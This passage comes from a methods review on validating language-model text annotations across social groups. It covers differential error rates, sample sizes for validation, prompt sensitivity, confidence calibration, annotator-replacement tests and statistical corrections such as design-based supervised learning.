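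This was luck, since Zephyr's estimate ranged from 36.6% to 47.0% with three other prompts. The other two models, Mistral and Qwen, greatly overestimated the share, at 75.2% and 70.6%. A researcher who switched from Zephyr to Mistral halfway through a study could have mistaken the difference between the models for a sudden rise in hate.

Errors like Zephyr's cancel at only one true prevalence, which is

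$$p^* = \frac{1 - Sp}{(1 - Se) + (1 - Sp)} = \frac{0.239}{0.316 + 0.239} \approx 0.43.$$

If Zephyr kept the same error rates in a collection where 10% of the tweets were hateful, it would report about 28%. The same problem affects comparisons between groups within the original collection. Suppose half the tweets came from a community where 33% were hateful and half from one where 53% were. Zephyr would report about 39% and 47%. The overall figure would still be correct, but the difference between the communities would shrink from 20 points to 9.

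In that example, the model treats both communities equally. A total can also hide unequal treatment, as *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) demonstrates with a regression. Suppose that a model rates how trusting people sound, and that its ratings are too high by $\delta/2$ for one group and too low by $\delta/2$ for another group of the same size. The errors average zero, so the overall mean is right. With $Z = 1$ for the first group, $Z = 0$ for the other and $\varepsilon$ for the error, the estimated difference between the groups shifts by

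$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z, \varepsilon)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)} = \frac{\delta/4}{1/4} = \delta.$$

If the model scores one group a quarter of a point too high and the other a quarter of a point too low, the reported difference between them is off by half a point.

### When the model labels the group

So far, the researcher has known which group each text belongs to. Often nobody recorded people's race or gender, so the researcher has to guess it from their names. Wrong guesses mix the groups together. If 90% of the people placed in each of two groups belong there, and the misplaced people are typical of their true group, the measured gap between the groups will be 80% of the real one. If they aren't typical, the measured gap can be wrong in other ways.

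The usual American method of inferring a person's race combines census tables of surnames with the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood. It tends to classify Black and Hispanic voters in richer areas as White, so it understates racial gaps in outcomes such as turnout. Language models may help. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) found that the best language model classified 83.8% of voters correctly, compared with 78.0% for a version of the usual method that also used first names.

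More importantly for a study's findings, the language models' errors were less closely tied to wealth. For Black voters in three southern states, the link between neighbourhood income and being mistaken for White was nearly half as strong as with the standard method, but for Hispanic voters it was no weaker. The language models' labels gave the most accurate estimates of racial gaps in turnout and in living in a richer area, while a statistical correction to the standard method gave more accurate estimates for party registration.

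This task uses names and addresses instead of passages of text, so it provides little evidence of how well the models interpret what people write. But it shows that the alternative to a language model has unequal errors too. Dasanaike also trained a simple classifier on the models' labels and used its probabilities to calculate intervals for the racial gaps. The intervals contained the true value for only 5 of 12 gaps in turnout and income, and for none of 6 in party registration.

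### Labels that outlive the study

A skew can spread beyond the study that produced it. Other researchers may train a classifier on the published labels, use them as gold labels to score new models, or cite the finding as established. If many teams use the same labelling model, their studies will share its errors, and a false gap found in ten studies may look like ten independent confirmations. TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn that whole areas of research could become biased in this way if everyone adopts the same tool.

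*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (Lu and Smith, 2025) compares RoBERTa classifiers trained on human labels with ones trained on labels from a language model. The source of the labels made little difference for film reviews. But when labels from a 7-billion-parameter model replaced human ones, macro-F1 fell from 79 to 61 for party manifestos and from 75 to 57 for toxic tweets. The classifiers trained on the language model's labels did poorly on the same rare categories as the language model itself.

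Extra labels of the same kind can't repair this. If $P$ stands for the true probabilities of each label, $P_S$ for those in the language model's labels and $\hat{P}$ for what the classifier learns, then

$$\text{error} \approx KL(P \,\|\, P_S) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[KL(P_S \,\|\, \hat{P})\bigr],$$

where $KL$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. More training labels bring the classifier closer to the language model, which reduces the second term. The first term is the language model's own error, and it stays. Lu and Smith call the rare labels "minority classes", which has nothing to do with minority groups of people. They did not test whether the classifier made more mistakes on some people's texts.

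Skewed labels can enter the small supply of public labelled data in a language such as Bengali. *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) used four commercial chatbots to label more than 58,000 Bengali comments, with instructions to answer "No" when unsure whether a comment was hateful or sarcastic. In a sample of 500 comments, people following the same instructions found 46 hateful ones, while Claude found 26 and the other three chatbots found between 9 and 11. The instruction may have caused much of this difference, but the researchers don't report a run without it that would test this.

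They then trained other models on these labels. One of the best, Mistral Nemo, scored a macro-F1 of 71 for hate speech against labels from the same chatbots. Against the human labels for the 500 comments, it scored about 44, no better than a program that always answers "No". It scored about as badly against Claude's labels for those comments, so the switch to human labels can't explain the whole drop. A later researcher who used such a classifier to compare Bengali with English would probably underestimate the amount of hate speech in Bengali.

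*Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, had a more favourable result. Its classifiers were trained on a GPT model's labels for 48,389 texts. They estimated almost exactly how many human-labelled texts opposed local housing or services for homeless people, after the researchers had tuned the cut-off for applying that label. But one of these classifiers had an average macro-F1 of only 35 across all the labels. As with Zephyr's 43.0%, the correct total is weak evidence that the individual labels are right.

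Two other studies did look at groups of people. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models partly on biographies that a language model had written, many of them from deliberately biased prompts. The models got better at identifying men's professions from biographies and worse at identifying women's. In a related hiring test, the bias grew when the researchers repeated the process several times. Labels that a language model assigns to human-written texts might have a weaker effect than the generated text used to train these models.

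*An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) addresses unequal errors more directly, although its machine-made labels came from ordinary classifiers. The researchers had a few good human labels and many machine-made ones whose accuracy differed between identity groups. Training on all the labels and then again on the human ones produced the most accurate classifier, but no method did best on every measure of fairness.

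No study seems to have traced a bias against one population from a language model's labels to a classifier trained on them, and then to a later study's findings. The first step would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could train one classifier on the human emotion labels for the Los Angeles tweets and another on GPT-4o-mini's labels for the same tweets. They could then check on held-out tweets whether the second classifier also mislabels dialect as anger.

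## Testing whether errors differ between groups

Törnberg gives an example of how a model can score well overall but often mislabel texts about one group. If 10% of the texts describe a minority and the model mislabels 30% of those, the mistakes amount to only 3% of the whole collection, which many reviewers would accept. A researcher has to measure accuracy separately for each group to find such a problem.

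### Drawing and labelling the sample

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether immigrant tenants sound angry more often than locally born tenants in their complaints to a housing office. The researcher should test whether the model's errors differ between these two groups, and should name the groups before seeing any results. Someone who checks 20 traits afterwards, from age to postcode, will probably find at least one that seems related to the errors just by chance.

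Next, the researcher finishes the codebook and the prompt. Törnberg insists that researchers validate only after this point, because a prompt adjusted to fit the validation texts will score too well on them. A researcher who rewrites the prompt because of the results needs new texts for the next test.

The researcher then draws complaints at random within each group, since a random draw from the whole collection might include very few from a small group. If some tenants complained many times, it is better to sample tenants and take one complaint from each, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same person's writing. For example, if 20 tenants supply ten complaints each and the errors on the same tenant's complaints have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 complaints estimate the error rate about as precisely as 105 complaints from different tenants.

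People who know the population label these texts without seeing the model's answers, because Törnberg reports that models can justify their labels so convincingly that coders risk being swayed. Those labelling the immigrants' complaints should be able to tell real anger from a polite phrase that sounds blunt in translation. If a different team labels each group's texts and one team is stricter, its strictness will look like a difference in the model's errors. Both teams can label some of the same texts to check for this.

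Finally, the researcher compares the model's labels with the human ones. Suppose there are 200 complaints per group, of which 60 are truly angry:

| | Locally born tenants | Immigrant tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Calm complaints the model left unmarked (specificity) | 133 of 140 (95%) | 119 of 140 (85%) |
| Angry complaints the model found (sensitivity) | 51 of 60 (85%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |

For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, measured on $n_1$ and $n_2$ texts, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

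$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}.$$

The difference in specificity is 10 points, with an interval from about 3 to 17. If 30% of complaints in both groups are angry, a difference in that range would create a false gap of between 2 and 12 points in the measured rate of anger. The two estimated sensitivities are identical, but the interval for their difference runs from −13 to 13 points, so the model could still be missing a much larger share of angry complaints in one group than in the other.

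Some traits, such as years of schooling, don't divide people into natural groups. In that case, the researcher can regress the errors on the trait, as Ashwin and colleagues did with the Rohingya interviews.

### How many texts to label

The researcher can work out in advance how many texts are needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

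$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For specificities of 0.95 and 0.85,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0475 + 0.1275)}{0.01} \approx 140.$$

Here $n$ counts only true non-cases, because an angry text provides no information about specificity. If 30% of the texts are angry, the researcher must label about 200 per group to get 140 that are not.

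For sensitivities of 0.85 and 0.70, the formula gives about 118 true cases per group. If 10% of the texts are true cases, researchers need to label nearly 1,200 texts per group to find that many. The table shows how the number of texts changes with the size of the difference and how common the label is.

| Difference to detect | Needed per group | Texts to label if 30% are true cases | If 10% are | If 2% are |
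|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity, 0.95 against 0.85 | 140 non-cases | 200 | 160 | 140 |
| Specificity, 0.95 against 0.90 | 430 non-cases | 620 | 480 | 440 |
| Sensitivity, 0.85 against 0.70 | 118 cases | 390 | 1,180 | 5,900 |
| Sensitivity, 0.85 against 0.80 | 900 cases | 3,000 | 9,000 | 45,000 |

When a label is rare, a small hand-labeled sample is enough to test whether false-alarm rates differ between groups, but testing whether miss rates differ requires a very large one. This is less of a problem for a study that compares percentages, because false alarms cause most of the error in those percentages when a label is rare. But a researcher who wants to know whether a model misses reports of torture more often in one group of refugees than in another needs the larger sample.

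Törnberg suggests a practical minimum of 20 to 30 examples of each category and recommends a power analysis for anything more precise. That minimum is enough to catch a model that fails badly. However, with 25 true cases per group, a researcher would have only about a 25% chance of detecting a difference between a sensitivity of 0.85 in one group and 0.70 in the other.

Researchers don't know exactly how common a label is before labelling starts, so they can label in batches and stop when each group has enough true cases. The decision to stop should depend only on the number of true cases, because stopping as soon as the groups' error rates look equal makes a finding of no difference more likely.

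Concentrating on the texts that the model marked doesn't help much, because the researcher still has to read a lot of unmarked texts to estimate how many cases the model missed. Suppose a group has 5,000 texts, 10% of them are true cases, and the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The model leaves about 4,465 texts unmarked, and only 100 of those, or about one in 45, are missed cases.

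Small populations may not have produced enough texts for this test. If a community has produced 300 interview answers and 10% contain the theme, there are only 30 true cases to test. Having people label all 300 answers would be quicker than trying to establish whether the model can label them accurately. If the collection will grow later, the researcher can still report the confidence interval for the difference between groups, however wide. With 30 true cases per group and a measured sensitivity of 80% in both, the data would be compatible with a difference of up to 20 points in either direction.

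### When group membership is unknown or sensitive

Researchers often don't know the ethnicity, religion or legal status of the people who wrote their texts, but they may not need to. If a study compares two districts, its comparison will be wrong only to the extent that the model's errors differ between them. A validation sample from each district will reveal the difference, even if the cause is a dialect that nobody recorded.

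If the claim is about the sensitive trait itself, the researcher can ask people in the validation sample for permission to use information about that trait, and someone outside the research team can hold it. That person needs to return only four counts per group: cases the model found, cases it missed, non-cases it marked as cases, and non-cases it left unmarked. If a group is so small that its counts could identify someone, those counts should be merged with another group's, although this could hide a difference between the two.

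Researchers can also infer the group from names, neighbourhoods or features of the writing. Wrong guesses shrink the measured difference in error rates, just as they shrink a measured gap in outcomes. If 10% of the people in each inferred group belong in the other one, a real difference in specificity of 10 points will typically look like 8 points, and the researcher will need about 220 non-cases per group instead of 140. If 20% are in the wrong group, the difference will look like 6 points and the researcher will need about 390. If many people are in the wrong group, finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

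A researcher can also write the same message in two dialects and compare the labels, as Törnberg did in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026). This requires no personal information, but invented messages may not resemble real ones.

### Why repeating a run is not enough

Researchers sometimes run the same model twice with the same prompt and report that the labels barely changed. This shows that the labels are repeatable, but a model can also repeat an error on every run, such as labeling text as angry because it is written in a dialect.

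In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether models give the same labels when rerun and whether the labels stay the same when the task is set up in other reasonable ways. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 designs, running each design three times. All the designs used the same definitions. They varied in whether the researchers asked for both labels in one request, in either order, or in two separate requests, whether they presented the tweets singly or six at a time, and whether they asked the model to state its confidence.

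The median kappa between runs was 0.91 when the researchers repeated a design with the same model, and 0.76 when they kept the model but changed the design. Between the model's labels and those chosen by the majority of human labellers, it was 0.54. Reporting only the 0.91 would have made the labels look much more trustworthy than they were.

The estimated share of hate speech in the same tweets also ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design. Showing the models six tweets at a time lowered the share they labeled offensive by an average of 5.9 percentage points. It raised the share labeled hate speech in three models and lowered it in four, so researchers could not apply a standard correction.

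For offensive language, the ordinary 95% margin of error with 3,000 tweets was about 1.5 points. It rose to 1.6 points after adding the variation between runs, to 11.1 after also adding the variation between designs, and to 12.8 after adding the variation between models. For hate speech, the margin grew from 1.7 to 17.7 points. These totals treat all seven models as equally reasonable choices, including Llama 3.1 8B, whose labels were much less repeatable than the others'. The uncertainty might be smaller with only strong models, although Reiter and colleagues did not test Claude or Gemini.

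The design also affects people, but differently. In an earlier experiment with these tweets, asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points. It raised the share that the models called offensive by 2.7 points. A pilot with human coders therefore can't show how a model will respond to a change in design.

A comparison between groups may be safer than a percentage for one group if the researcher uses the same design for both. Reiter and colleagues point out that this works only if the design affects both groups equally. If batching lowers the reported share of anger by 6 points in each group, the difference between them stays the same, but if it lowers one by 6 points and the other by 2, the difference changes by 4 points. The tweets study did not compare groups of writers, so it can't show whether equal or unequal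 effects are more common.

Researchers can check this in their own data without extra human labels. They can run the full collection, or a large random part of it, under two designs and see whether the difference between the groups changes. If it does, at least one of the answers is wrong. If it doesn't, both could still be wrong in the same way, so researchers still need the human-labelled sample.

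Rewording the prompt can matter as much as changing the design. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) used 20 prompts with the same meaning to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they called for, such as a person, a number or a place. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39.2% to 75.6%. GPT-4o mini was least accurate with a prompt that began by telling it to imagine that someone had asked the question, and most accurate with one that told it to examine the question's meaning.

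The same exercise with 1,200 fact-checked statements appeared much more stable. Both models rated each statement on a six-step scale of truthfulness, and GPT-4o mini's score stayed between 0.755 and 0.770 across the 20 prompts. Liu concludes that tasks based on factual knowledge are less sensitive to wording. This conclusion is doubtful because the scoring gave partial credit for near misses. If the six steps are evenly spaced, a program that gave every statement the same middle rating would score 0.70. When Liu counted only exact matches, the ratings were not very stable, with pairs of prompts agreeing on between 46% and 71% of the statements.

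One remedy is to run several prompts and take the most common label. On the question-sorting task, this raised agreement between repeated GPT-4o mini labellings from 0.71 with one prompt to 0.95 with ten, and average accuracy rose by roughly 9%. But Liu warns that voting can reinforce a consistent mistake. If a model labels text in a dialect as angry however the prompt is worded, all ten prompts will produce the same wrong label.

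The model's stability over time needs a separate check. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that companies may change online models without notice. A team that labels one group's texts in March and the other's in June could mistake the effect of an update for a difference between the groups. Labelling both groups' texts in mixed order avoids this, and rerunning the validation texts at the end can reveal a change.

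### Whether stated confidence can replace the test

If a model could identify its own mistakes, researchers could save a lot of work by keeping the high-confidence labels and having people check only the rest. Ibrahim and Zaki tested how well this would work in their 2026 rerun. The table gives the median across 15 tasks for five language models and the decision model Jev. A lower calibration error is better.

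| Model | Calibration error | Texts with confidence of at least 0.9 (%) | Accuracy on those texts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 25.9 | 86.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19.2 | 95.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 9.5 | 94.2 |
| Jev | 0.157 | 37.6 | 81.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86.2 | 63.7 |

The three Claude models were much better calibrated overall than the others, and their highly confident labels were usually right. However, Sonnet 5 was highly confident about fewer than one text in ten, so people would have had to check almost all of its labels. Luna was highly confident about most texts and wrong about more than a third of those.

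The median can also look good when confidence is almost uninformative on one task. Jev gave 78% of the empathy replies a confidence of at least 0.9 but was right on only 38% of those, about the same as its 37% accuracy on all the replies. On figurative language, by contrast, it was right on 97.5% of its most confident labels. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore advise checking confidence against a small set of human labels for each new construct, so the researcher needs a validation sample anyway.

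To compare groups, the researcher would also have to check calibration within each group. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to every text and is right on 90% of group A's texts and 70% of group B's. If the groups are the same size, the model is perfectly calibrated overall but underconfident about group A and overconfident about group B. Jev's low calibration error on Indian English doesn't replace this check, because that task tested only grammar.

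Reiter and colleagues also found that a model's stated confidence matched how often it would agree with itself much better than how often it would agree with a person. For offensive language, the calibration error was at most 0.059 against the same model's labels under another design, and 0.218 against an individual human's labels. A model may therefore state high confidence in labels that are consistently wrong for one group.

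Asking the models for confidence scores also changed their labels, raising the share of tweets they called offensive by 2.3 points and lowering the share they called hate speech by 1.0. A researcher who plans to use confidence scores should ask for them during validation too, so that the test uses the same prompt as the study.

### Tests for replacing annotators

Several statistical tests assess whether a model could replace a human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes one that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts. It omits one annotator at a time and checks whether the model's labels match those of the remaining annotators at least as well as the omitted annotator's labels do.

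For example, suppose the test leaves out Maria. On 100 texts, the model matches the other annotators better than Maria does on 10, Maria matches them better on 16, and they tie on 74. Ties count for both, so the model does at least as well as Maria on 84 texts and Maria does at least as well as the model on 90. If $\rho_f = 0.84$ is the model's share and $\rho_h = 0.90$ is Maria's, the model beats her if the data show that

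$$\rho_f > \rho_h - \varepsilon.$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ allows for the model being cheaper than a human annotator. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, who cost more. The model's shortfall of 0.06 is clearly within a margin of 0.2 ($t = -2.75$) but not clearly within 0.1 ($t = -0.79$). The test repeats this comparison for every annotator, corrects for the number of comparisons, and passes the model if it beats at least half of the annotators.

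The same labels can therefore fail the test if Maria is a crowd worker and pass if she is an expert. This makes sense for deciding how to spend a budget, but less sense for deciding whether a finding is right, because an error biases a study just as much when the human annotator is expensive.

When the annotators are reliable, the test can still show where a model works. Calderon and colleagues found that every model they tried on images of skin lesions passed for features involving colour but struggled with features involving shape. They recommend testing each domain separately, and a researcher can treat each group's texts as a domain. With five groups and three annotators each, the researcher would correct for 15 comparisons and report the number of groups in which the model passed.

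The test requires the same annotators to label every text, which is difficult with crowd workers. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their test draws a random sample of texts, takes three human labels for each, and replaces one with the model's. It then compares the agreement among the labels before and after the replacement. If $R_h$ is the agreement among the humans and $R_m$ is the agreement with the model included, the model must satisfy

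$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > 0$$

in at least 95% of repeated samples. If the humans' agreement is 0.60, the model may lower it to just above 0.56.

In the main results, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). Trying several kinds of prompt and keeping each model's best one raised this to 95 (47%). About 100 texts were often enough for a model to pass. Comparing sensitivity between groups for an uncommon label takes far more, 1,200 texts per group, because it measures a difference in errors rather than whether a model can replace a typical annotator. A model can be an acceptable replacement in both groups and still make more false alarms in one of them.

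Omar and colleagues also tested whether models matched different groups of annotators. They used conversations that people had rated for safety, and divided the raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the researchers combined all the raters. Only Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed among Latinx raters.

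This result shows how a pooled test can miss a possible problem, but it does not prove that the three models misrepresent Latinx raters. A model can fail because the data are too noisy to show that it is good enough. The raters' agreement with each other was only 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend using the test. At that level, a model may pass even if it lowers agreement to just above 0.12. The researchers also used each model's best prompt, which gives every model several chances to pass by luck.

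If nobody recorded the raters' groups, Omar and colleagues suggest a stricter version of the test, in which a model also fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin. A model that always gives the majority's label would make the labels look more consistent while hiding the views of raters who disagree. This version can detect that some disagreement has disappeared, but it can't identify whose opinions were lost.

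Neither test can detect a mistake that the model and the annotators share, a limit of any comparison with human labels. Calderon and colleagues recommend using expert annotators where possible and always reporting how well the annotators agreed, partly because a researcher could otherwise make a model look good by comparing it with careless annotators.

### What to report

The most general current guideline is the GUIDE-LLM checklist, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026 as *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. According to GUIDE-LLM's *Expert panel*, 80 researchers from fields including psychology, political science, economics and sociology developed it. Researchers using the checklist should describe how they used language models, why they made particular choices and what they did to ensure responsible research. If they used several models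 for different purposes, they should fill in the relevant parts separately for each.

Other researchers also need enough detail to repeat the annotation. Reiter and colleagues recommend reporting the model and its version, the full prompt, whether the model labelled texts singly or in batches, whether it had to state its confidence, the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) and the date. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to describe the human annotators' expertise, training and instructions, and encourage publishing the human labels.

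A study that compares groups should also report how it chose the validation texts in each group, who labelled them and how well those people agreed. It should give the four counts for each group, because a reader can't recover them from an overall F1 score. For the housing complaints, the counts for the immigrant tenants would be 51 angry complaints found, 9 missed, 21 calm ones wrongly marked as angry and 119 correctly left unmarked. A reader can use these and the locally born tenants' counts to work out both error rates, their confidence intervals and how large a false gap the errors might create between the groups.

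## Correcting the estimates or changing the method

Researchers can use the four counts for each group to remove a false gap as well as expose it. Suppose the housing office holds 10,000 complaints from each group of tenants, and the model labels 29% of the locally born tenants' complaints and 36% of the immigrants' complaints as angry. People have also labelled a random sample of 200 complaints from each group.

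Among the locally born tenants' 200 complaints, the model missed 9 angry ones and wrongly marked 7 calm ones, so its total was 2 too low, or 1 percentage point. Among the immigrants' 200, it missed 9 and wrongly marked 21, so its total was 12 too high, or 6 points. The researcher applies these errors to the full collection:

| | Locally born tenants | Immigrant tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Angry, according to the model | 29% | 36% |
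| Average error (human label minus model label) | +1 point | −6 points |
| Corrected for each group | 30% | 30% |
| Corrected with the pooled error of −2.5 points | 26.5% | 33.5% |

The pooled correction gets the overall rate of anger right, at 30%, but leaves the false 7-point gap unchanged. A study that compares groups therefore has to correct each group's estimate using the errors measured in that group.

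### The formula and its relatives

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, turned this idea into a general method called design-based supervised learning. In its simplest form, it replaces the label of text $i$ with

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{Y}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i).$$

Here $\hat{Y}_i$ is the model's label, $Y_i$ is the human label, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the researcher chose the text for human labelling. $R_i$ is 1 if people labelled the text and 0 if they didn't, so a text without a human label keeps the model's label.

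In the housing example, $\pi$ is 200/10,000, or 0.02, so each complaint that people read stands for 50. A calm complaint that the model marked as angry gets the value $1 + 50 \times (0 - 1) = -49$, and an angry one that it missed gets 50. These values are useless as labels for single complaints, but they add up correctly. For the immigrants, the sum is $3{,}600 - 50 \times 21 + 50 \times 9 = 3{,}000$, which is 30% of 10,000. The researcher can use the values as the outcome in a regression. If the regression includes the tenants' group, it corrects each group's estimate using that group's own errors.

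The full method replaces $\hat{Y}_i$ with a prediction of the human label, which a small statistical model makes from the language model's label and other known facts, such as the tenant's group. The researcher splits the human-labelled texts into, say, five parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no text helps to predict its own label. Bad predictions make the final estimate less precise but don't bias it.

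Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) starts from the estimate based on the model's labels and subtracts a "rectifier" calculated from the texts that have both kinds of label. For a simple percentage and a simple random sample, the arithmetic is the same as in the table.

Economists have known for decades that a small set of accurate measurements can correct a large set of poor ones. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, apply this to regression. The researcher runs one regression on the model's labels and another on the model's errors (model label minus human label), and subtracts the second coefficient from the first:

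$$\hat{\beta}_{\text{corrected}} = \hat{\beta}_{\text{model}} - \hat{\beta}_{\text{error}}.$$

For the tenants, the first coefficient is the 7-point gap. The model's error goes from −1 in one group to +6 in the other, so the second coefficient is also 7 points and the corrected gap is zero.

Ludwig and colleagues point out that correction also leaves researchers with much less to gain from trying prompts until one produces the desired result. In their data on financial news, changing only the prompt or the model could reverse the estimated relationship between good news and a company's later share price. After correction, the estimates from every prompt and model target the same quantity, the one that human labels would give.

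### How much the model's labels add

A researcher with 200 human labels per group could also ignore the model. For the immigrants' complaints, the human labels alone give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/200}$, or 3.2 points. The corrected estimate depends on how much the human and model labels differ. They differ on 15% of the complaints, by 6 points on average, so with a very large collection the standard error is

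$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15 - 0.06^2}{200}} \approx 0.027,$$

or 2.7 points. That is about as good as having 287 human labels instead of 200.

For the locally born tenants, the standard error is 2.0 points. Correction therefore removes the bias in both groups but leaves more uncertainty about the group that the model handles worse. The researcher would need labels for about 370 of the immigrants' complaints to reach 2.0 points for them as well.

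If the model is poor enough, the simple correction gives a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. Zephyr, the small model whose mistakes cancelled out in Kotte's hate-speech test, mislabelled 27% of the tweets. With 200 human labels from a large collection of similar tweets, Zephyr's corrected estimate would have a standard error of 3.7 points, compared with 3.5 for the human labels alone.

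Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, prevent this by giving the model's labels a weight, $\lambda$, between 0 and 1. The corrected average of $n$ texts becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\lambda\hat{Y}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \lambda\hat{Y}_i)\right).$$

With a weight of 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. The researcher picks the weight that makes the estimate most precise. For the immigrants' complaints it is about 0.64, which lowers the standard error from 2.7 to 2.4 points. For Zephyr it is about 0.45, which lowers the standard error to 3.1 points, less than with the human labels alone.

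With the best weight and a very large collection, each human label is worth $1/(1-r^2)$ human labels used alone, where $r$ is the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. A correlation of 0.9 makes 200 human labels worth about 1,050. Even if the model labels a million texts, a correlation of 0.5 makes those 200 labels worth only about 267, and a correlation of 0.3 makes them worth about 220.

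### What the correction assumes

The most important requirement is that people label a random sample. The chance of selection may differ from text to text, but the researcher must know it, and it can't be zero for any text. Someone who checks only the complaints that the model marked as angry will find the false alarms but none of the angry complaints that the model missed. Removing only the false alarms would lower the estimate to 25.5% in both groups, but the true share is 30%. Using complaints that a colleague happened to have read would be even worse, because nobody knows how well they represent the rest.

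The sample must also come from the collection under study. Egami and colleagues exclude cases where the texts of interest don't yet exist when people do the labelling. A correction based on labelling errors in this year's complaints may not work for next year's, especially if a new group of tenants has arrived.

The human labels must also be accurate, and in studies of underrepresented groups this may be the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the people labelling the immigrants' complaints recognise every angry one but, like the model, mistake the 21 blunt, calm ones for angry. They will mark 81 of the 200 as angry, so the "corrected" rate for immigrants will be 40.5%, and the false gap will grow from 7 points to 10.5.

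Taking a majority vote doesn't remove errors in human labels if the labellers share a misunderstanding. Chew and Williams (2026) tested this in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, using about 116,000 comments between Wikipedia editors to examine whether logged-in editors made fewer personal attacks. The reference coefficient, from a separate panel of crowd workers, was −1.42. When they corrected a classifier's labels with the majority of two ordinary labels, the estimate was about −1.09, and the 95% confidence interval excluded the reference coefficient in all 200 repetitions.

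Their remedy adds a second correction. Two people label a random sample of texts, and an expert then decides the labels for a random part of that sample. The expert's decisions correct the ordinary human labels, which in turn correct the model's. The expert can focus on texts where the two people disagreed, but must also review some where they agreed, because both may have been wrong. This brought the average estimate to −1.41. The estimate was also more precise than one based only on the texts the expert had labelled, although this advantage disappeared in a simulation with a weak classifier, unreliable labellers and few expert decisions.

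Chew and Williams suggest having people label 10% to 20% of the collection and an expert settle 10% to 25% of those. For the housing complaints, this would mean at least 1,000 human labels per group and 100 expert decisions. The expert should know how the tenants express anger, since the method can't detect the expert's mistakes.

Finally, the confidence intervals rely on having enough labels. If people check 20 complaints from a small group and the model is right on all of them, the formula gives a correction of zero with a standard error of zero. The model could still be wrong on up to 14% of that group's complaints.

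### Using more human labels where the model is weaker

The housing example suggests using a larger share of the human labels for the group that the model handles worse. Mehrotra and colleagues automated this for cases in which the groups are the raters of the text, not the writers. Their method, Perspective-Driven Inference, estimates a separate average for each demographic group of raters.

In their tests, a language model first rated every text, and the researchers could use only 200 of about 1,000 human ratings. They took 100 of these at random and used them to train a program to predict the model's error from the rater's demographics. They then chose the other 100 in batches, favouring raters from groups for which the program predicted large errors, and weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

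The table compares this with uniform sampling, using the same kind of correction. The errors are in percentage points, averaged over 20 trials.

| | Human ratings from the group: uniform | Adaptive | Group's error: uniform | Adaptive | Average error across groups: uniform | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, aged 50 and over | 9.2 | 12.2 | 13.63 | 11.23 | 6.35 | 7.10 |
| Offensiveness, aged 50 and over | 21.6 | 25.8 | 5.64 | 5.24 | 3.86 | 6.04 |
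| Sarcasm, Black raters | 22.9 | 31.7 | 8.67 | 8.21 | 8.59 | 9.51 |

On offensiveness, both kinds of correction were far more accurate than GPT-5.2's uncorrected estimates, which were off by at least 24 points for people aged 50 and over. The adaptive sampling itself helped less, slightly improving the estimate for the hardest group but increasing the average error in all three tests. On offensiveness, it reduced the error for older people by only 0.4 points and raised the error for people aged 18 to 34 from 2.38 to 7.31 points.

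This sampling method can also collect too few ratings from a group whose judgements the model predicts poorly. On offensiveness, it took an average of 6.8 ratings from Black people, compared with 9.0 under uniform sampling, even though several other studies found that models match Black raters' judgements of the same comments less well. The first 100 ratings would have included only four or five from Black people, too few to learn how large the model's errors were for them. A researcher who already knows which groups matter would do better to set a minimum number of labels for each.

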